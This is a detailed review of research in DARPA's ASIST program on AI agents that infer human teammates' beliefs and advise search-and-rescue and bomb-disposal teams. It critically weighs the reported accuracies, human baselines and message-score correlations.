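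### How good were the inferences about markers?

Li and colleagues trained the network on 12 missions and tested it on four, using labels the experimenters assigned by hand. Its average accuracy over ten training runs was 70.5 percent. The researchers recruited 102 observers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch clips from the same four missions. The observers' majority answer about the markers was right 58.5 percent of the time, and an observer at the 90th percentile scored 77.8 percent. On questions the network wasn't tested on, the majority was right less often, 20.3 percent of the time about which player had which map and 32.7 percent about what a player would do after seeing a marker.

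The comparison with human observers is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model had reached human-level performance. The observers had to identify the legend each player had received at the start, while the model had to identify the one the player was using at the time. The model had also learned from 12 labelled missions, and the observers had no such training.

The model may not have done much better than guessing. Two of the three players start with legend A, so if nobody switched, a program that always answered "A" would be right 67 percent of the time. Li and colleagues don't report how often players used each legend. With only four test missions, a few players who switched early could change the result considerably.

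The model also considered each player separately, so it could not use the fact that exactly one player had a different legend, or represent what Red thought Blue's markers meant. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021) built the one-odd-player rule and a shared team legend into the University of Arizona's probabilistic model. That model identified the player with legend B in 65 percent of missions in cross-validation and in 41 percent of 12 further missions. Human observers scored 33 percent on those 12 missions, the same as chance.

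Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission, because teams that agree on what the markers mean are likely to keep those meanings in the second. Carnegie Mellon's 16 missions came from nine teams, so most teams must appear twice, and the network may have been trained on one of a team's missions and tested on the other. The Arizona model often went wrong when players hardly used the markers or invented their own meanings, such as using a 2 for rubble. Carnegie Mellon's "other" category at least allows for this.

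The researchers seem to have combined their two approaches in *Theory of Mind Modeling in Search and Rescue Teams* (2022), presented at RO-MAN, a conference on human-robot interaction. Oguntola is listed as a co-author in Li's *publications*. That October, Sycara gave a talk with the same title at the *Workshop on Human Theory of Machines and Machine Theory of Mind* (2022), part of the IROS robotics conference in Kyoto. Her abstract describes a modular model that explicitly represents beliefs, changes in belief and the resulting actions, whereas the 2021 network mapped counts directly to a legend. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) later proposed rewarding artificial agents for predicting one another's beliefs.

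### A model of the observer's memory

A separate Carnegie Mellon group started from a psychological theory of how people make decisions from experience. In *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) modeled the observer as storing what it has seen as memories and giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. A memory's activation is ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d) plus random noise, summing over each past time t′ when the observation occurred, with d set to 0.5. An observation from four steps ago adds 0.5 to the sum and one from 100 steps ago adds 0.1, so old memories fade but never quite disappear. DARPA and the Army Research Office paid for the work. The acknowledgements don't mention ASIST, but the program probably funded it, because the grant number (W911NF-20-1-0006) is very close to the one for Soares and colleagues' ASIST grant (W911NF-20-1-0002).

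The model and 198 human observers predicted which of four objects a simulated agent in a small grid would go for. The model was right 60 percent of the time in simple grids and 35 percent in complex ones. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's, although it had data from 500 episodes and they had watched 20. In a version of the Sally–Anne test, the model correctly predicted that agents that learned from experience would return to an object's old location if they hadn't seen the object move. Its predictions were wrong for randomly moving agents because they seldom went back to the old location, from which the model inferred that they had seen the object move.

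## Did the agents match human judges, and did their advice help teams?

In ASIST's own evaluations, the agents judged lone rescuers more accurately than human observers did, but judged teams less accurately. Agents began advising teams in Study 3, but neither that study nor Study 4 produced clear evidence that their advice raised scores.

### Judging a lone rescuer

Huang and colleagues (2023) compared three of the six agents with human observers in Study 1. Four times per mission, each agent and observer inferred which of the three knowledge conditions the player was in. They also predicted whether the player would rescue each victim who came into view. Huang and colleagues identify the agents only by number, but they cite Carnegie Mellon's work for agent 3 and the University of Arizona's for agent 7.

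| | Knowledge condition | Next rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Agent 3 (Carnegie Mellon) | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| Agent 6 | 64% | 76% |
| Agent 7 (Arizona) | 80% | 96% |

The observers were three graduate students who had helped run the experiments for more than six months and had played the game. They knew far more about the game than the online recruits in Carnegie Mellon's own studies. They also found out each player's true condition after judging that player's three missions, so they could learn from their mistakes.

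Carnegie Mellon's 13-point lead on knowledge conditions is fairly impressive, because the experimenters set the right answers in advance. The conditions affected how people played. Those who knew about both the signals and the points averaged 398 points, against 342 for those who knew about neither. But observers can't always tell what players know from how they behave. One player who had been told about neither rescued only critical victims in the first five minutes, and an observer wrongly concluded that the player knew what each type was worth. The player may just have noticed that the critical victims would soon die.

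The three-point lead on rescues means much less. The observers worked in real time without replaying the video, and any victim they failed to note counted as an error. Hearing players say which type of victim they planned to save next also sometimes misled the observers. One player said "yellow", meaning critical, and then rescued a regular victim. Some players later explained such changes of plan by saying that a victim they passed by might be hard to find again.

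The developers reported their own agents' accuracy, and they may not all have tested it the same way. Huang and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues' transfer-learning paper for the 70.4 percent figure, but that paper's triage experiment used recordings of rule-based programs, so it's unclear whether the figure describes predictions about people.

### Judging a team

For Study 2, Freeman and colleagues kept back 24 of the 128 missions for testing. After 4, 9 and 14 minutes, agents and human observers predicted the team's final score and inferred which map each player had and which player had the reversed marker legend. They also predicted whether the player with the reversed legend would enter a room after seeing a teammate's marker.

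The human baseline was better than every agent on all four measures, and on this test no agent met DARPA's goal of predicting about as well as a human coach. The agents beat guessing in nearly all cases, by 0.35 on average compared with 0.47 for the humans. The agents came closest to the humans on final scores and maps, and were furthest behind on the two measures that involved false beliefs. Their inferences about legends improved during a mission, as they saw players place and respond to more markers. Freeman and colleagues give no separate score for Carnegie Mellon's agent, and no agent was consistently the best.

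This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that Carnegie Mellon's marker model had reached human-level performance, but the two tests were very different. Li and colleagues' observers were online recruits who watched short clips. Freeman and colleagues' observers watched videos showing all three players' screens and positions, and could hear the players talking. An observer who heard two players argue about what a 2 means would have little left to infer, whereas the agents worked mainly from the testbed's stream of game data.

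The two studies also asked different questions. Li and colleagues' model labelled each player separately, which makes a correct guess more likely. Freeman and colleagues asked which of three players had a different legend from the other two, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. They also tested on 24 missions, compared with Li and colleagues' four.

Conversation may help explain why people did worse than the agents in Study 1 and better in Study 2. The rescuers in Study 1 worked alone, and software can count their many small actions more reliably than a tired student can. In Study 2, teammates told each other what they were thinking, which people are good at following.

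### Sending messages to teams

In Study 3, a medic, an engineer and a fast-moving transporter had 17 minutes to find victims, stabilise them and carry them to the right place for their injuries. Each team played two missions. One of the six agents watched and sent short text messages to one or more players. The agents could see what the players saw and did, but didn't know in advance where the victims were.

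Some teams instead had a human advisor who watched the mission, and others had no advisor. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, report that teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams without one. This result also matters for judging the agents, because it means that either advice was of little use in this task or the experiment had too few teams to detect the benefit. Pynadath and colleagues, who built the University of Southern California's agent, don't report how teams with an agent compared with teams that had no advisor.

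Most of the other published findings are correlations between the messages a team received and how well it did. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports 2,067 messages in 232 missions, about nine per mission. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) describes how three of the researchers sorted the messages into 14 types. In a companion paper, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (2023), the same group pooled the data from all six agents and compared the mix of messages in each team's second mission with its score.

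| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | How many stabilised victims still need moving | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | How many minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Explicit theory of mind | A player seems to need help | 14.5% | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" | 30.2% | −0.24 |

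The result for motivation is plausible, since in one mission an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and "Great job adapting your behavior!" 11 times. But these correlations are modest (the largest accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores), and we can't tell from them whether the messages caused the difference.

The main problem is that agents chose their messages based on how the team was doing. The University of Southern California's agent, for example, could point out that a player wasn't responding to a teammate's requests. Teams that received this message averaged 46 unanswered requests per mission, compared with 26 for teams that didn't. Comparing the two groups would make the message look harmful even if it helped.

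This could also explain why teams that received more theory-of-mind messages had lower scores (a correlation of −0.29). When things are going badly, an agent tells a player that they seem to need help. Information messages are likely to have the opposite bias, since an agent can only report that five stabilised victims are waiting if the team has already found and stabilised them. If the agents had withheld a random half of their messages, the researchers could have separated the effect of a message from the reason for sending it.

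### Carnegie Mellon's advisor

The published analyses of Study 3 contain little about Carnegie Mellon's own agent. Bendell and colleagues report one result for it, that teams got victims out sooner after discovering them when more of the agent's messages shared information (a correlation of −0.56, p = 0.039). Those figures correspond to a sample of only about 14 teams. Bendell and colleagues don't report how the agent chose its messages, how many it sent or how its teams scored.

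Bendell and colleagues suggest that even the shorter delay might be a slightly bad outcome. A team may do well by stabilising victims, gathering them in one place and moving them all near the end, which lengthens the delay.

It may also be a coincidence. Bendell and colleagues' tables cover nine types of message, six outcomes and five of the six agents, which allows for up to 270 correlations. At their threshold of 0.05, about 14 of these would appear significant even if no type of message had any effect, and the tables list 20. They acknowledge that this liberal threshold raises the risk of false positives, and present the analysis as exploratory.

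Study 4 changed the task from rescuing victims to disposing of bombs. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) names the two agents as ATLAS, from Carnegie Mellon, and RITA, from Dynamic Object Language Labs and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Disposing of a bomb could take up to three tools in the right order. The tools came in three colours and nobody could carry more than two, so players often needed each other. The agents gave advice about teamwork, such as how to share information or support a teammate, and players chose their replies from a menu.

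The analysis pools 1,095 missions across the two agents, so it can't show whether ATLAS or RITA did better. It found no clear performance benefit over what might be expected from human-only teams. Teams with more gaming and navigation ability, or stronger social skills, tended to rate their advisor more highly. The team's score made no notable difference to these ratings, so a good rating is weak evidence that the advice helped. The sample is smaller than the number of missions suggests, because only 276 people took part and one of them played 131 times. The agents had no memory of a player's earlier missions, so they gave veterans much the same advice as beginners.

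Adam Fouse of Aptima, the company that shared the evaluation work, made a similar assessment in 2024. He told Arizona State University that the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had been "a bit limited", and that AI as a real-time team member was still in the future.

### TED and the Southern California advisor

Carnegie Mellon also contributed to other teams' agents. Its Team Effectiveness Diagnostic (TED) was an analytic component, meaning a shared module that turned game data into measures any agent could use. TED measured a team's collective effort and communication, and whether the team used suitable strategies and made appropriate use of its members' skills. Pynadath and colleagues credit TED to Carnegie Mellon but don't name its builders. A second Carnegie Mellon component, BEARD, profiled players' anger, anxiety, gaming experience, sense of direction and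 ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes.

The University of Southern California's agent relied on components like these because it had no model of the building or the individual players. It estimated five hidden qualities of the team: coordination, motivation, the handling of emotions, and how well members kept track of resources and of one another. Its designers drew a network of assumed causes and effects by hand, using background knowledge and what they call "significant guesswork". In this network, a player's high anxiety score on BEARD lowers the team's expected ability to handle emotions, and congratulating a player is likely to raise both the team's motivation and TED's measure of effort.

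The agent updated its estimates as new measures arrived. When the conditions for a message were met, it calculated how much the message should improve the five qualities and chose the option with the highest expected value. It could congratulate a player, ask an idle team whether something was wrong, or remind everyone that time was running out, but it could send each type only once per mission.

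The thirteen teams that worked with this agent had the lowest mission scores of any group and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. They had also generally scored lower on tests of game skill beforehand, and their agent sent the fewest messages, so the low scores don't show that its advice did harm. These teams had the best score for collective effort, ahead even of teams with a human advisor. That score probably came from TED, and if so, a team can rate highly on TED's measure of effort and still do badly at the task.

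Pynadath and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after each message. After the agent pointed out that a player wasn't responding to requests, unanswered requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. This is weak evidence of an effect, since a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 18 about 12 percent of the time. The agent also stepped in when the problem was bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. Behaviour improved in only 2 of 20 missions after a more general suggestion that somebody help a player with several outstanding requests.

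### Did the tasks require theory of mind?

Nikolos Gurney, a co-author of the Southern California paper, argues in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* that ASIST's agents had little use for theory of mind because teams could excel without much social interaction. Reasoning about other minds takes computing power and can lead to mistakes, so he thinks an agent should do it only when people have different information and the situation is too complex for simpler reasoning.

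Some of the advice in Study 3 fits this criticism. Bendell and colleagues write that the agents' advice came entirely from their theory of mind, but an agent needs only a clock to tell players that three minutes are left. The messages that correlated with higher scores were mostly factual ones like this. Given the problems with the correlations, this supports the criticism only indirectly. A proper test would compare two versions of the same agent, one with a model of the players' beliefs and one without.

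The marker-legend task in Study 2 is the best counterexample, because an agent that ignored the player's false belief would often be wrong. Even here, though, a program could count how often a player enters rooms marked 1 and rooms marked 2, and predict the next entry from those counts without representing what the player thinks the numbers mean. It would need several examples first, whereas an agent that had already inferred the legend from the player's own markers could get the first prediction right. Freeman and colleagues averaged accuracy over all such encounters, so their results don't distinguish between the two methods.

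The marker task also stopped producing false beliefs before the agents started giving advice. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* reports that every player in Study 3 had the same markers with the same meanings. The agents therefore never had the chance to warn a team that one member was misreading the markers, the kind of advice that most clearly requires a theory of mind. Players still had different information (only the medic could identify a victim's injury, for example), but they could ask each other. Gurney's criticism is therefore more convincing for Study 3 than for Study 2.

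### Adapting to unfamiliar partners

Sycara's group has since worked on agents that act alongside a partner instead of advising a team. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could cooperate with a partner it had never met in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. They trained a pool of simulated partners, grouped them by how well they worked together, and trained a specialist agent for each group. During a game, neural networks infer the partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion, and the program switches to the specialist for the group the partner most resembles. In six of seven kitchens, this method did at least as well as a single agent trained with all the partners when the agents could see everything, and it did so in all seven when their view was limited. Predicting basic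 actions such as moving left worked nearly as well as predicting intentions, so the advantage may have little to do with understanding what the partner wants. All the partners were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people. The paper's acknowledgements list a different DARPA program, EMHAT, but not ASIST.
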